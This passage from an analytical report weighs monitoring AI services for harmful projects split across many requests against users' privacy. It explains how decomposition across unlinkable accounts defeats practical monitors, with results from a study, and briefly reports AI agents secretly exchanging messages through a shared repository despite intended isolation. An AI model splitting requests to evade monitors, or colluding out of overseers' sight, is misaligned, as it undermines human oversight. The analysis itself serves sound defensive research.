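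In a service without accounts, every request comes from a stranger. For the designs discussed so far, preventing requests from being linked therefore measurably increases either false blocks or missed projects. Keeping accounts is unfair in another way, because the rule that keeps these errors low works by distrusting newcomers, and the 0.8% case had hardly any honest newcomers. Repeated attempts weaken the protection further, with or without accounts.

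### The test with practical monitors

The theorem does not show how far real monitors fall short of the ideal. To measure this, Sun and colleagues needed projects whose parts ordinary users could plausibly want. They began with 500 synthetic programming tasks, each with an unauthorised purpose, and ran the code only in a closed environment. They used nine tasks to develop the procedure and screened the other 491. A task passed if commercial models refused it when asked directly, if a smaller model without safety training couldn't complete it alone, and if its parts, requested separately, worked when assembled. Of the 491, 262 passed, and they kept the 91 for which they had at least 10 ordinary requests for every part.

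Language models wrote the ordinary requests, each for the same piece of software as the project's request but in a harmless setting. Sun and colleagues kept an ordinary request only if its answer passed the same software tests as the answer to the project's request. They also added a large volume of unrelated traffic, mostly real chatbot conversations. They set each monitor's thresholds using separate tasks and allowed it to refuse at most 1% of the ordinary requests and 0.5% of the unrelated ones.

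The main test covered 21 tasks that had played no role in setting up the monitors. Each project made one attempt.

| Monitor | Projects that succeeded | Ordinary requests for the same parts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Best practical monitor within both limits | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| One log for all users, with perfect knowledge of what each request supplies | 0% | 22.3% |
| Hypothetical monitor that knows the pooling groups | 0% | 0% |

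The best practical monitor, adapted from the sequential monitor mentioned earlier, kept a running summary of related requests. Three others did slightly better, with success rates of about 94% to 95%, but refused more than 1% of ordinary requests. The rest stayed within the limits by refusing nothing, or almost nothing, that any project needed. One of these was adapted from the cluster monitor of Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, which had caught most of the campaigns in its own test.

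Most of the monitors' scores separated requests for a project's parts from unrelated traffic almost perfectly, with an AUC of about 0.97 to 0.99, so misunderstanding the requests does not explain why the monitors failed. The same scores were close to useless for separating the project's own requests from ordinary requests for the same parts, with an AUC between 0.49 and 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. The best monitor refused 0.65% of the projects' requests and 0.64% of the ordinary ones, so it stopped projects almost by chance.

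The clearest result of the test is the contrast with the hypothetical monitor in the last row, which answers every ordinary request and refuses only the answer that would complete a set in one group's hands. The pooled log in the row above already reflects a perfect understanding of programming, so the monitor's only advantage is information about where the answers go.

### How far the results reach

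Some of the test's findings on practical monitors may not last. All the monitors that used a language model as judge used the same small one, with 2 billion parameters, to keep the experiment affordable. A stronger judge would probably recognise dangerous combinations more often, but the formula's limit would still apply as long as the project's requests look like everyone else's.

The main uncertainty is whether a project's requests really do look like ordinary ones. Sun and colleagues built this condition into their test. They kept all the requests fixed and ran 64 rounds, changing in each round which of the matching requests counted as the project's. The experiment therefore confirms what happens if the requests are indistinguishable, but it can't show how often real projects meet that condition. A flaw in their collection also illustrates how easily requests can be made distinguishable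 by accident. Every ordinary request opened with the same 162 characters, which the projects' original requests lacked, and several monitors could tell the two apart almost perfectly until the researchers deleted this opening.

In the tests described earlier, a specially trained detector and the cluster monitor both picked up some traces, which suggests that careless or automated projects do leave them. A simple extension of the formula shows how much such traces help a monitor. If the monitor refuses the project's request for the cheapest part *ρ* times as often as an ordinary one, the project's success rate falls to 1 − *ρB/D*, with a minimum of zero. In the example with 70 ordinary requests and a 1% limit, a *ρ* of 10 would cut the success rate from 93% to 30%. On a second set of tasks, Sun and colleagues measured a median *ρ* of 1.03 across 1,381 threshold settings.

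Sun and colleagues list other limits. The tasks are synthetic and come only from programming. The traffic is also constructed, because no public dataset records which accounts belong together or who shares answers outside a service. Their percentages therefore describe a mechanism under stated conditions and can't be used as forecasts for a working service. They also treated each part as belonging to one task, which makes the required refusal rate look too high, because in practice one refusal might disrupt several projects. When they let 80% of the parts overlap between tasks, the refusal rate needed to stop everything fell from 17.5% to 13.4%.

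### One log without names

Some providers might hope to protect privacy by storing requests without accounts or names and checking each new request against all the stored ones. This uses the shuffled archive, from the table of arrangements near the beginning, for monitoring. The service records that somebody has received A and somebody has received B, and it refuses C because it can't rule out that the same person has both.

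With perfect knowledge of what every request supplies, using the pooled log stopped every project but also led to the refusal of 22.3% of the ordinary requests for the same parts (third row of the results table). This percentage is based on 2,167 ordinary requests, while the 17.5% is based on 11,393, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading. Refusing only the least popular part of each task would have blocked 17.1% of the same 2,167 requests.

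The pooled log causes more false blocks because the order of arrival determines which part the provider refuses. In the example with 10, 20 and 40 ordinary requesters for parts A, B and C, the provider answers requests for the first two parts to appear and then refuses everyone who asks for the third. If the requests arrive in random order, A appears last with a probability of 61%, B with 29% and C with 10%. The expected number of false blocks is 0.61 × 10 + 0.29 × 20 + 0.10 × 40, or about 16. A provider that refused A from the start would cause 10.

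That simpler rule needs hardly any memory. To pick the part to refuse, the provider has to know roughly how many people ask for each one, which it can learn from anonymous counts without keeping any requests. When every user looks new, storing everybody's requests protects no better than a fixed list of refusals could. Stored requests become useful for catching divided projects when the provider can link some of them, or when their contents contain clues.

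Linking requests by account alone has the opposite fault. On the second set of tasks, Sun and colleagues gave the monitor the same perfect knowledge of requests but kept a separate log for each account. The monitor refused no ordinary requests, but it also failed to stop any project spread over unconnected accounts.

Sun and colleagues warn that counting refusals as a share of all innocent requests can make a monitor seem less harmful than it is. Few people ever ask for these parts, so a provider could argue that 22% sounds worse than it is. In one of the traffic mixes, the parts made up 0.061% of innocent requests, or 610 in a million, and a pooled log that refused a quarter of those would turn away about 155. But the 0.061% reflects the mix that they chose and a catalogue of only 23 tasks, and a real provider would worry about many more. The average also hides how unevenly the refusals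 fall, because the service refuses somebody whose job depends on C every time.

### The same problem in statistical databases

Database researchers faced this problem decades before language models existed. A *statistical database* gives its users totals, counts and averages but keeps individual records secret. In *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases*, Adam and Wortmann (1989) give the example of a hospital where doctors may read a patient's file but researchers may only retrieve statistics. In *Secure Databases*, Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979) studied how hard it is to protect such a system from users who infer secrets from the answers to a series of questions. The secret corresponds to the harmful project, and each permitted statistic corresponds to one of its parts.

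One defence was to stop each user from asking about groups that overlap too much. If every group must contain at least *K* records and two groups may share at most *r*, a user needs at least 1 + (*K* − 1)/*r* questions to uncover a record, which is five when *K* is 20 and *r* is 5. Adam and Wortmann considered such numbers too low to be a practical obstacle and noted that the rule is ineffective when several users cooperate.

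*Query auditing* is more exact. The auditor logs the questions it has answered and checks whether a new answer, combined with the old ones, would reveal a secret. People originally did this by reading through the logs. Chin and Ozsoyoglu (1982), in *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases*, found a way to store the history compactly and check it automatically. Their method, which Adam and Wortmann call Audit Expert, treats every sum as an equation. If three employees' salaries are *x(1)*, *x(2)* and *x(3)*, a question about their total pay becomes the row (1,1,1), and a question about the total for the first two becomes (1,1,0). The auditor keeps these rows in a matrix and looks for combinations that isolate one person. Subtracting the second row from the first gives (0,0,1), which reveals the third employee's salary, so the auditor refuses whichever of the two questions is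 asked second.

Now suppose that Ann asks for the total of all three salaries and Ben asks for the total of the first two. An auditor with a separate matrix for each user finds nothing wrong, because neither matrix isolates anyone's salary. If Ann and Ben share their answers, they can subtract one total from the other to get the third salary. The auditor's records are the same whether or not they share them, just as the service's log was the same in the two worlds.

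An auditor that can't rule out collusion must therefore keep a single matrix for all users, as if they were one person. This protects the secrets but quickly exhausts the database. In a hospital with 1,000 patients, an auditor can answer at most 999 sums that don't follow from earlier answers, since the thousandth would determine every record. With separate matrices, each researcher has an allowance of up to 999, but with a single matrix all researchers share one allowance, and those who arrive late find it used up. Xiong's lecture slides *Statistical Databases* list collusion among the open challenges of auditing, along with reduced usefulness for legitimate users and the long audit trail.

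The database auditor still has the easier job, because it has a complete list of the secrets and, for sums, can calculate exactly whether a set of answers reveals one of them. An AI provider has no such list of harmful projects and must judge from ordinary language what each answer contributes. Databases can also add random noise to their answers, which protects individuals while leaving averages useful, though a group that pools many noisy answers can still improve its estimates. A noisy answer is less useful in the split design, where a slightly wrong delivery plan may overload the van.

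### What a refusal gives away

In auditing, a refusal can also disclose the fact it was meant to protect. Shmatikov's lecture slides *Query Auditing* illustrate this with an example by Kobbi Nissim. A user asks for the sum of three secret numbers and learns that it is 15. The user then asks for the largest of the three, and the auditor refuses.

The largest of three numbers that add up to 15 can't be below 5, and it equals 5 only if all three do. If the largest were 7, the answer would not reveal which number it was or what the other two were, so the auditor would have given it. The user can therefore infer from the refusal that all three numbers are 5. The auditor leaked the secret because it used the true answer to decide whether to refuse.

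*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposed a stricter auditor that decides whether to answer a question using only what the user already knows, which includes the earlier questions and answers and the new question, but not the new answer. The user could then predict every refusal and would learn nothing from it. To be safe, the auditor has to refuse if the new answer would be revealing under any set of records that fits the earlier answers. It therefore blocks more harmless questions. After disclosing the sum, for example, it would always refuse to name the largest number, even when the true values made the answer harmless.

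Pooling everyone's questions undermines this remedy, because one user doesn't know what the others have asked. If Ben has never used the database before and the auditor refuses his first question, he can infer that somebody else has asked something closely related. A pooled log in an AI service would have the same effect. If a company asks for C, which is harmless by itself, and is refused, it could conclude that other customers have recently obtained A and B. In a small industry, it might guess which customers. A fixed rule that always refuses the least popular part reveals nothing about other users, because it doesn't depend on what they asked.

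## What do linked and stored requests cost the people who make them?

In the last example, one customer got a hint from a refusal about what others had asked. Someone who reads a stored log that groups requests by sender can learn far more. A single request may reveal little about its sender, just as one part of a divided project reveals little about the whole, but linking the requests can expose both the sender and the project.

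### The AOL search log

In 2006 the internet company AOL posted three months of its users' web searches on its research site for anyone to download. World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006) reports 21,011,340 new queries from 657,426 accounts, about 32 per account. AOL had replaced each account name with a number, using the same number for every search from that account. According to TeachPrivacy, a blog on privacy law, the company believed the release threatened nobody's privacy because it had removed the identifying information.

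Barbaro and Zeller (2006), in *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, identified an AOL user from searches that had been released under a number instead of her name. She had run hundreds of searches, on subjects such as "numb fingers" and "60 single men". She had also looked for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in one subdivision and several people with the surname Arnold. Barbaro and Zeller followed these clues to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who recognised the searches when a reporter read some of them to her. Schneier (2006), in *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data*, quoted the story and remarked, with some sarcasm, that anybody could now mine the same file for terrorists.

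Clues of this kind narrow the field by multiplication. If *N* people could have made the searches, clue *i* fits a share *f(i)* of them, and the clues are independent, then about

*N × f(1) × f(2) × … × f(n)*

people fit all of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that *N* is 300 million, that one person in 20,000 lives in the right town, that one in 500 has the right surname and that one in 30 belongs to the right age group. Separately, the clues leave 15,000, 600,000 and 10 million candidates. Together they leave one. But nobody can multiply them without knowing that the searches came from the same person, and AOL's numbers supplied that knowledge.

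Isak and Dressman's inventory combines requests in much the same way as Barbaro and Zeller did, but only for attacks that an expert has listed. Barbaro and Zeller could use any distinctive detail.

What a person wants is also easier to misread than who the person is. Arnold told The New York Times that she often looked up medical conditions for her friends, and that she had searched for nicotine because a friend needed to quit smoking. The reporters identified her correctly from the log, but anyone who used it to judge her health would have been wrong. A reviewer who checks a linked history for signs of a harmful project could misread the person's purpose in the same way.

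### Harms from a safety log

A thief who copies a linked log gets every user's history already sorted. In *Why the AOL Search Fiasco Matters*, the legal scholar Geist (2006) argued that search companies shouldn't keep such data for any significant period, because of hackers, police "fishing expeditions" and the companies' own mistakes. AOL released its file through such a mistake, and nobody could undo it. A spokesman apologised to Arnold and admitted that the company could do little. UPI's *AOL snafu disrupts Georgia woman's life* (2006) reported that the release had turned her life upside down.

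Employees are a risk even if no outsider gets in, because someone has to read requests to review an alarm. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) reports that Anthropic logs all human access to the requests it retains for its most capable models. These logs discourage snooping and help in investigating it, but they can't make an employee forget a customer's secrets. False alarms make this worse. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* (2026) says that Anthropic can keep content it has flagged for up to two years and that approved reviewers can read it. If most flagged accounts are innocent, as in the example with ten million accounts, most of the people whose requests are kept longest have done nothing wrong.

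A company may also reuse a log for something its users never expected. AOL collected searches in order to answer them, then released them to help researchers, and harmed users without intending to. According to Forrester, Anthropic has promised not to train new Claude models on the retained requests or to use them for anything except safety. How much the second promise protects users depends on what counts as safety, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published its specific criteria for judging activity unsafe. Forrester also suggests that the retention rule brings customers' data closer to being seen by the government, because the rule coincides with a White House framework for sharing new models before release. This inference is weak, since a company can share a model without sharing anyone's requests.

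A stored history can lead to wrongful suspension because it looks complete. Several months of requests may persuade a reviewer to suspend an account when no single request would have, even if the pattern has an innocent explanation. The requests may also come from more than one person. The World Privacy Forum pointed out that several people might have used each AOL account, and in a shared office account one employee's odd request can count against everyone.

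Users may also censor themselves, for example by not asking about an illness or a legal problem. This is hard to measure because unasked questions don't appear in logs. Businesses' reactions are easier to see. Many declined to use Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's most capable model at the time, after Anthropic made retention a condition in June 2026. Anthropic wrote in August that the rule would be unpopular and that the company could lose business if competitors didn't adopt one too. These reactions show that retention drives some customers away, but not how many of those who stay ask less.

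### A court order against deletion

A court can order a provider to keep records it intended to delete. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output log data that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company over copyright and wanted the data kept as possible evidence. The users whose conversations OpenAI had to keep were not parties to the case.

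The order had no fixed end date. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that it covered people who used ChatGPT on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and most developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API). OpenAI would normally have removed their deleted chats and API records within 30 days. Customers of ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu were exempt, as were API customers with *zero data retention*, a contract term under which the provider doesn't keep prompts and responses after processing them, with stated exceptions.

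The court confirmed at a hearing on 27 May that the order excluded Enterprise customers, so their protection depended on the court's view of the case. Customers with zero data retention had firmer protection, because OpenAI had no stored conversations from them to preserve.

OpenAI fought the order, arguing that users put sensitive matters, from financial details to discussions of wedding vows, into chats they expect to disappear, as Malwarebytes' *OpenAI forced to preserve ChatGPT chats* reports. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, by the law firm Duane Morris, says that the court refused to reconsider or narrow the order within days of making it. The news report *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* says that a district judge later rejected OpenAI's objections too, and suggested that the company's user agreement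 already allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings. Many deletion promises contain a similar exception, which users have little reason to notice until a court relies on it.

The two sides agreed to end OpenAI's general preservation duty. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended it as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving output from accounts associated with about 90 listed domains, most of them news sites, wherever the requests came from.

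OpenAI said later in October that it still held a limited set of user data from April to September 2025. It kept the data separate from its other systems, allowed only a small legal and security team to open it, and said it would not give the data to The New York Times or the court at that time. The set probably begins in April, before the order, because OpenAI had not yet deleted that month's data when the order arrived.

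### Test questions and other secrets

Requests can be sensitive without containing anything about a person. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, tests AI systems on puzzles that the systems should never have seen. If a developer could train on the puzzles, a high score would no longer show that its system can handle something new.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required 30 days' retention, and the foundation would not expose its private questions to that. It offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing the questions over. The refusal follows from ARC Prize's testing policy, which requires zero data retention agreements with all the providers it tests. ARC Prize acknowledges in the policy that some questions may still leak over time, because it has to send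 them to outside companies. As a second defence, it releases a new version of its benchmark roughly every year.

Anthropic's promise not to train on retained requests would answer much of this concern if the foundation could verify it. But a customer can't easily check what happens inside a provider's systems, and nobody can make a leaked question secret again. The retention rule, adopted for safety, also affected people outside the dispute by delaying an independent test of the model. In July, Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that a test of Fable on the newest version of the benchmark was still pending.

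ARC Prize's *Results* now lists scores for Fable 5 of 98.5% and 89.2% on the two older versions and no score on the newest. The table doesn't give the terms of those tests. Anthropic has since let eligible business customers use the model without retention, which may have removed the obstacle.

### When the user is the victim

A lack of records can harm users too. Suppose a thief steals the bakery's password and uses its account to send 400 requests at three in the morning, none of them about deliveries. A provider that knows the bakery usually sends one delivery problem each morning would notice the change, but a provider with no record of normal use would see only requests with valid credentials from a paying customer's account.

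The bakery would then pay the thief's bill, and might also lose its account if a safety check flagged the thief's requests. A record of the requests could help the bakery prove that someone else had taken over the account. A customer appealing a suspension caused by a false alarm may also need the earlier requests to explain the suspicious one.

Much of this protection doesn't depend on the text of requests, because times, volumes and network addresses would often be enough to reveal the takeover. These details can show when somebody works or travels, but they reveal less than the conversations themselves. A thief who imitated the bakery's habits would be harder to notice, and the text might then help to detect the theft.

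People who never chose to use the service, such as those deceived by the fake dating personas, also have an interest in detection. But the evidence of the deception included what the victims had written, so a stored log can protect victims and also expose their intimate messages.

### What European law asks of a security log

European data-protection law doesn't forbid safety logs, but it gives them no general exemption. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets out principles for handling personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable living person. The law still covers a log that replaces names with numbers, as AOL's did, if someone can reasonably work out who the people are. The foundation's puzzles are not personal data, so the foundation has to protect them by contract.

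*Purpose limitation* requires a provider to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to use it later in a way that is incompatible with them. The regulation's preamble recognises network security and fraud prevention as legitimate interests, so a safety log can have an acceptable purpose, but "safety" alone is vague. Users and regulators can check a more specific purpose, such as detecting attempts to obtain malware in parts, and a provider that states one couldn't then simply pass the log to its marketing department.

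*Data minimisation* requires that data be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose needs. The misuse a log is meant to detect therefore determines what it may contain. A provider that only wants to catch probing could justify keeping a count of refusals but not the requests themselves. Even to catch projects divided over many requests, it might need only an inventory like Magnet's, not the full text.

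Sun and colleagues found that when all users look new, storing requests protects no better than a fixed list of refusals. In such cases, a provider would struggle to argue that the storage is necessary. It could make the log more useful by linking accounts more closely, but it would then have to justify handling more personal data as well.

*Storage limitation* allows a provider to keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. Data used for public archives, research or statistics can be kept longer, with safeguards. Article 5 doesn't set a number of days, but it makes the provider responsible for showing that it complies. A provider therefore needs a better reason for its retention period than the chance that old requests will be useful one day.

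### How long to keep requests

Storing requests for longer lets a monitor see more of a slow project. It also helps investigators who discover a new way around the safeguards check whether anyone used it earlier. According to Forrester, Anthropic cites novel attacks, misuse spread over several requests, new jailbreaks and a reduction in false alarms as reasons for its rule.

To see what extra time buys, suppose that a provider deletes each request after *T* days. A monitor can compare all the parts of a project at once only if no more than *T* days pass between the first request and the last. If these durations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of *m* days, the share of projects that fit inside the log is

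*1 − e^(−T/m)*.

A user who sends *n* requests a day has *n·T* requests on file. The table uses invented values of *m* = 20 days and *n* = 10 requests a day.

| Retention period | Projects that fit inside the log | Requests on file for one user |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 30% | 70 |
| 30 days | 78% | 300 |
| 90 days | 99% | 900 |
| 365 days | Almost 100% | 3,650 |

Storing a user's linked requests for a month instead of a week makes another 48% of projects fully visible and adds 230 requests to the user's file. Storing them for a year instead of three months makes only about 1% more projects fully visible but adds 2,750 requests.

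A single theft would expose *n·T* of this user's requests, and an intruder who stayed unnoticed for *t* days could copy *n·(T + t)*. A preservation order similarly covers the requests on file when it arrives and any received afterwards. If OpenAI had kept deleted chats for a year, the May 2025 order would have covered deleted chats going back to the previous spring. A short retention period limits how many past requests an order covers, but it doesn't protect requests sent while the order is in force.

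The table's conclusion depends on how long projects last. If projects lasted 200 days on average instead of 20, a 30-day log would hold only 14% of them in full and a one-year log 84%, which would strengthen the case for keeping requests longer. These shares aren't detection rates, because a monitor might detect some projects from a few of their parts.

Providers can't easily learn how long projects really last from the ones they catch. A provider that deletes everything after 30 days will mostly catch projects short enough to show up within 30 days, so 30 days will look like enough when it checks its own records.

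## Does it work to let only the translator keep records?

A retention period limits how many old requests a thief or a court can obtain, but the provider also has to decide which part of the system keeps them. In the split design, the translator is the natural place because it already has to read every request in plain language, so logging them there doesn't expose them to another component. The solver could then receive as little information as its designers want, while a monitor compares requests on the translator's side.

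### The log and the reset

For each request, the translator records a pseudonym for the account, the request in plain language, the formal problem and the answer. The pseudonym is a random number that stays the same for every request from one account. The solver receives only the formal problem, and the provider resets the solver after each answer. An entry for the bakery might contain account 7301, a message asking for the morning's route, a file with four numbered nodes (the only part sent to the solver) and the finished plan.

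All four fields help the monitor. The pseudonym links requests. The plain request may include a purpose or a cargo that the formal problem leaves out. The answer shows what the user obtained. The formal problem lets a reviewer check the translation and notice repetition more easily, since two differently worded requests can produce the same formal problem.

Privacy researchers have built similar splits to protect users from powerful remote models. *Need to Know* (2026) describes one of them, PAPILLON, which uses two small models on the user's side. One rewrites the query for the remote model, and the other combines the reply with the original query. In the design discussed here, the provider runs the translator and keeps the log, so the user has less protection. Research on these systems is still useful because it measures how much information about a person or task reaches the solver.

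### A condition that testers can check

For a given formal problem, nothing the solver receives should depend on who asked or on what anyone asked before. This condition is more exact than "the solver knows nothing about its users," which is too vague to test.

This condition is close to *noninterference*, a concept that Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced for computer security. They describe a system as a machine that changes its state when users give commands and shows each user some output. Let *w* be a sequence of commands, *view(w, u)* what user *u* sees after it, and *purge(w, G)* the same sequence without the commands of a group *G*. Then *G* does not interfere with another group if

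*view(w, u) = view(purge(w, G), u)*

for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in the other group. In other words, nobody in the second group can tell whether the first group did anything. A "user" can also be a program, so the solver can count as one.

Full noninterference between customers and the solver would be useless, because the solver would never receive a problem. Goguen and Meseguer also define a weaker policy, *channel control*, under which two groups can affect each other only through specified commands. In the split design, a customer's only such command would be to submit a formal problem through the translator. Information may then flow from the customer to the translator and from the translator to the solver, but not directly from the customer to the solver. In *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies*, a note on a 1992 report, Reid says he thinks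 the report gives the accepted extension of noninterference to such policies.

Channel control is still too weak for a stateless solver. Suppose the bakery changes its address and submits problem *p*, and then a florist logs in and submits problem *q*. Under channel control, the address change and the login must not affect what the solver receives. But the file for *q* could still carry the florist's name, and the solver could still have *p* in memory. Ruling out both takes a stricter condition, which goes beyond what Goguen and Meseguer wrote. Let *input(w)* be everything the solver receives in the last episode of history *w*, including the file, any clock reading, any stored data and the state from which it starts. Then

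*input(w) = input(w′)*

must hold for any two histories that end with the same formal problem. If the system involves chance, the two inputs must have the same probability distribution.

A tester can check this with two accounts that have very different histories. In each of 1,000 trials, the tester picks one account at random and submits the same formal problem from it. A program that sees everything the solver received then guesses which account was used. If the condition holds, the program should be right about 500 times. It would reach 550 by luck less than once in 1,000 such tests, so a score that high would be strong evidence of a leak. A score near 500 is weaker evidence that there is no leak, because another program might find a clue that this one missed.

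Mathematical proof can cover part of the system. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a probabilistic form of noninterference for programs that call language models, though the guarantee doesn't cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. It is harder to establish what a language model's output reveals about its input. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes tracking labelled information through such a model as an open challenge.

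The condition deliberately doesn't limit what the formal problem reveals, because it only compares cases in which that problem is the same. Goguen and Meseguer likewise excluded what they called the aggregation problem, in which someone infers unauthorised information from information they are allowed to have. A translator that wrote the customer's name into every file would meet the condition, so the design needs a separate limit on the content of formal problems. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labelling each output with an estimate of how much information it carries about its input. For example, if 1,024 customers are equally likely to have sent a file and its contents narrow them down to 16, the file carries six bits of information about the sender.

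### Personal detail in the formal problem

A translator can remove names and exact figures and still reveal what the user is doing. *Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a health authority that must share scarce medical supplies among hospitals. If the translator replaces every name and number with a placeholder, the request still mentions hospitals, priorities and shortages, which suggests an emergency. In the paper's experiments on 100 tasks, when the local model removed only sensitive values, a model that saw everything sent to the cloud identified the user's intent on its first guess 93% to 99% of the time.

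Their own system, PriCon, cut this to nearly zero by restating the task as mathematics and then giving it a different story. The story suits a user who wants to hide a task from a cloud company, but it would be a mistake for a solver that is supposed to have no knowledge of people, because it adds another human setting. A plain mathematical form works better for this solver, although Wang and colleagues found that it leaves a few clues.

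The numbers in a file can also identify the sender. The bakery's translator could multiply all distances by a random factor each morning without changing the best route. But scaling preserves the ratios between the distances, so somebody with two of the files could still match them. Rounding the distances would make matching harder, but it could also make a longer route look as good as the shortest one.

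Pei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, avoid sending most of the real numbers. Their system answers numerical questions about charts and recordings in these steps:

1. A local model turns the chart or recording into a text record that people can read.
2. A small local model changes the names and the topic in both the evidence and the question.
3. A program replaces the numbers, except for whole numbers from 0 to 15 that aren't years, using a conversion table that stays on the local side.
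4. The remote model receives the altered material and returns a short program for calculating the answer.
5. The local side puts the original numbers back into this program and runs it.

On 4,000 test questions, the system kept 92.43% of the accuracy of an unprotected remote model, a drop from about 81% to 75%. A model-based audit still found original content in 7.95% of the requests sent to the solver. At that rate, about 16 of the bakery's two hundred files would leak something. The reset would stop the solver from combining these leaks, but each would still be visible in its own episode. The system checks each altered request before sending it and withholds any that fail and can't be repaired. Pei and colleagues say these checks aren't a formal privacy guarantee.

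This method works when the solver only has to write a calculation. A solver that must search for the best delivery route itself needs the real figures or a scaled version of them, because the substitute numbers don't preserve the ratios between distances.

Capable solvers seem to need less personal detail than weak ones. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, searched for the most heavily redacted version of each prompt that still produced a good answer. For open-ended prompts, they could remove 85.7% of the sensitive details for GPT-5, but only 19.3% for a model with half a billion parameters. However, models were poor at predicting which details were unnecessary, and tended to make details vaguer when they could have deleted them. A translator that relies on its own judgement will therefore probably send the solver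 too much. A strict file format with no free-text fields would prevent some of this, but it would also reject problems that don't fit.

### Order and timing

A solver that resets can't compare the arrival times of two files, but it may be able to read a clock during an episode. If it receives a small routing problem at five in the morning, it could guess that a bakery or a newspaper distributor sent it. A problem's place in the queue or the computing time allowed for it could also reveal something about the customer, for example if premium customers get longer searches.

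The provider can remove the clock, give problems of the same size the same computing time, and release requests in batches in random order. At 60 requests an hour, a ten-minute batch contains ten requests on average, and each waits about five minutes. At night, with six requests an hour, a batch contains one on average, so there is hardly anything to mix it with. The provider would then have to pay for dummy problems or make customers wait longer.

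The monitor needs some of the information that the solver must not have. Sun and colleagues note in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that timing and network routes are useful but imperfect signs that requests belong together. Before shuffling the requests, the translator should therefore record when each one arrived. This adds a fifth field to the log and makes it more revealing.

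### Refusals and revisions

The monitor refuses requests based on a user's history, so that history affects which problems the solver receives. Suppose a tenth of the people who ask for C already have A and B, and the translator refuses all of them. A request for C that reaches the solver, combined with knowledge of this rule, would then reveal that the sender doesn't already have both A and B. That is only about 0.15 bits of information, and it doesn't violate the exact condition above, because the file for C is the same whoever sends it.

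The provider can remove this effect by sending every problem to the solver and withholding the answer afterwards if necessary. The monitor would then also see the answer before deciding. But the provider would pay for computation that nobody uses, and its log would contain harmful answers that no customer received.

Revisions can reveal more to the solver than refusals do. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains that language models often can't translate a complex problem correctly in one attempt, so engineers have them improve the formal version over several calls. If the solver sees every draft in one episode, the differences between drafts show what the translator misunderstood and perhaps what the customer cares about. Wang and colleagues account for this by judging privacy over the whole exchange, including follow-up requests. The provider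 can give each draft a new episode, but then the solver has to restart its search each time.

### Shared storage

The reset has little effect if files from one episode remain available in the next. Temporary folders, caches and software repositories can all accidentally serve as memory.

Engineers may not notice such a path until something uses it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a security evaluation that OpenAI ran in July 2026 with AI agents it had meant to isolate from one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software repository, which METR understands was not explicitly designed to keep users' activity separate. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that contributed to the investigation, adds that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned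 message boards in training since May. A solver that only reads a file and returns an answer would have far fewer opportunities to communicate than these agents, which ran at the same time and had many software tools. But the case shows that a provider can't assume components are isolated just because it intended them to be.

The usual remedy is to start every episode from a fresh copy of the solver, with no network connection and no storage that it can write to and read later. If a fresh copy takes 20 seconds to load and a typical problem takes five seconds to solve, each request occupies the machine for 25 seconds instead of five. To test the isolation, the provider can have one episode write a random marker and then search for it in everything that later episodes can read. If a marker gets through only once in 1,000 attempts, the provider needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of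 detecting the leak.

### Later training

The provider may want to train the next version of the solver on the formal problems in the translator's log, because they show what customers need. The new version would then learn from two hundred bakery files at once, even if every earlier version had reset after each file. Such training violates the exact condition, because the solver's starting state would depend on earlier requests.

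*Differential privacy* is a partial remedy. It limits how much any one customer's records can change the trained model. If *D* and *D′* are two sets of training data that differ only in one customer's records, then for every set *S* of possible resulting models,

*P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S)*,

where a smaller *ε* means stronger protection. Most versions also allow a small extra term. Zhou and colleagues point out that such training makes models less useful and takes more computation.

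The larger problem is that differential privacy hides individuals but lets the model learn what many people have in common. The solver might learn nothing identifiable about the bakery and still learn that deliveries rise before weekends and fall in August. This protects the customer but gives the solver the general knowledge of human habits that its designers meant to keep out. The surest way to avoid this is to train only on problems generated by a computer program, but the solver may then be worse at the problems customers send.

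### Five ways to use the service

Even if the solver stays ignorant, the translator's log helps detect misuse spread over many requests only if it contains those requests and the monitor can connect them. None of the monitoring studies described so far tests this design, so the entries in the table are inferences from their findings about other systems. As before, the entries assume that a harmful project needs answers A, B, C and D.

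| How the requests arrive | Does one translator's log contain all four? | Can its monitor connect them? |
|---|---|---|
| From one account | Yes | Yes |
| From one person with many accounts | Yes | Only with other evidence |
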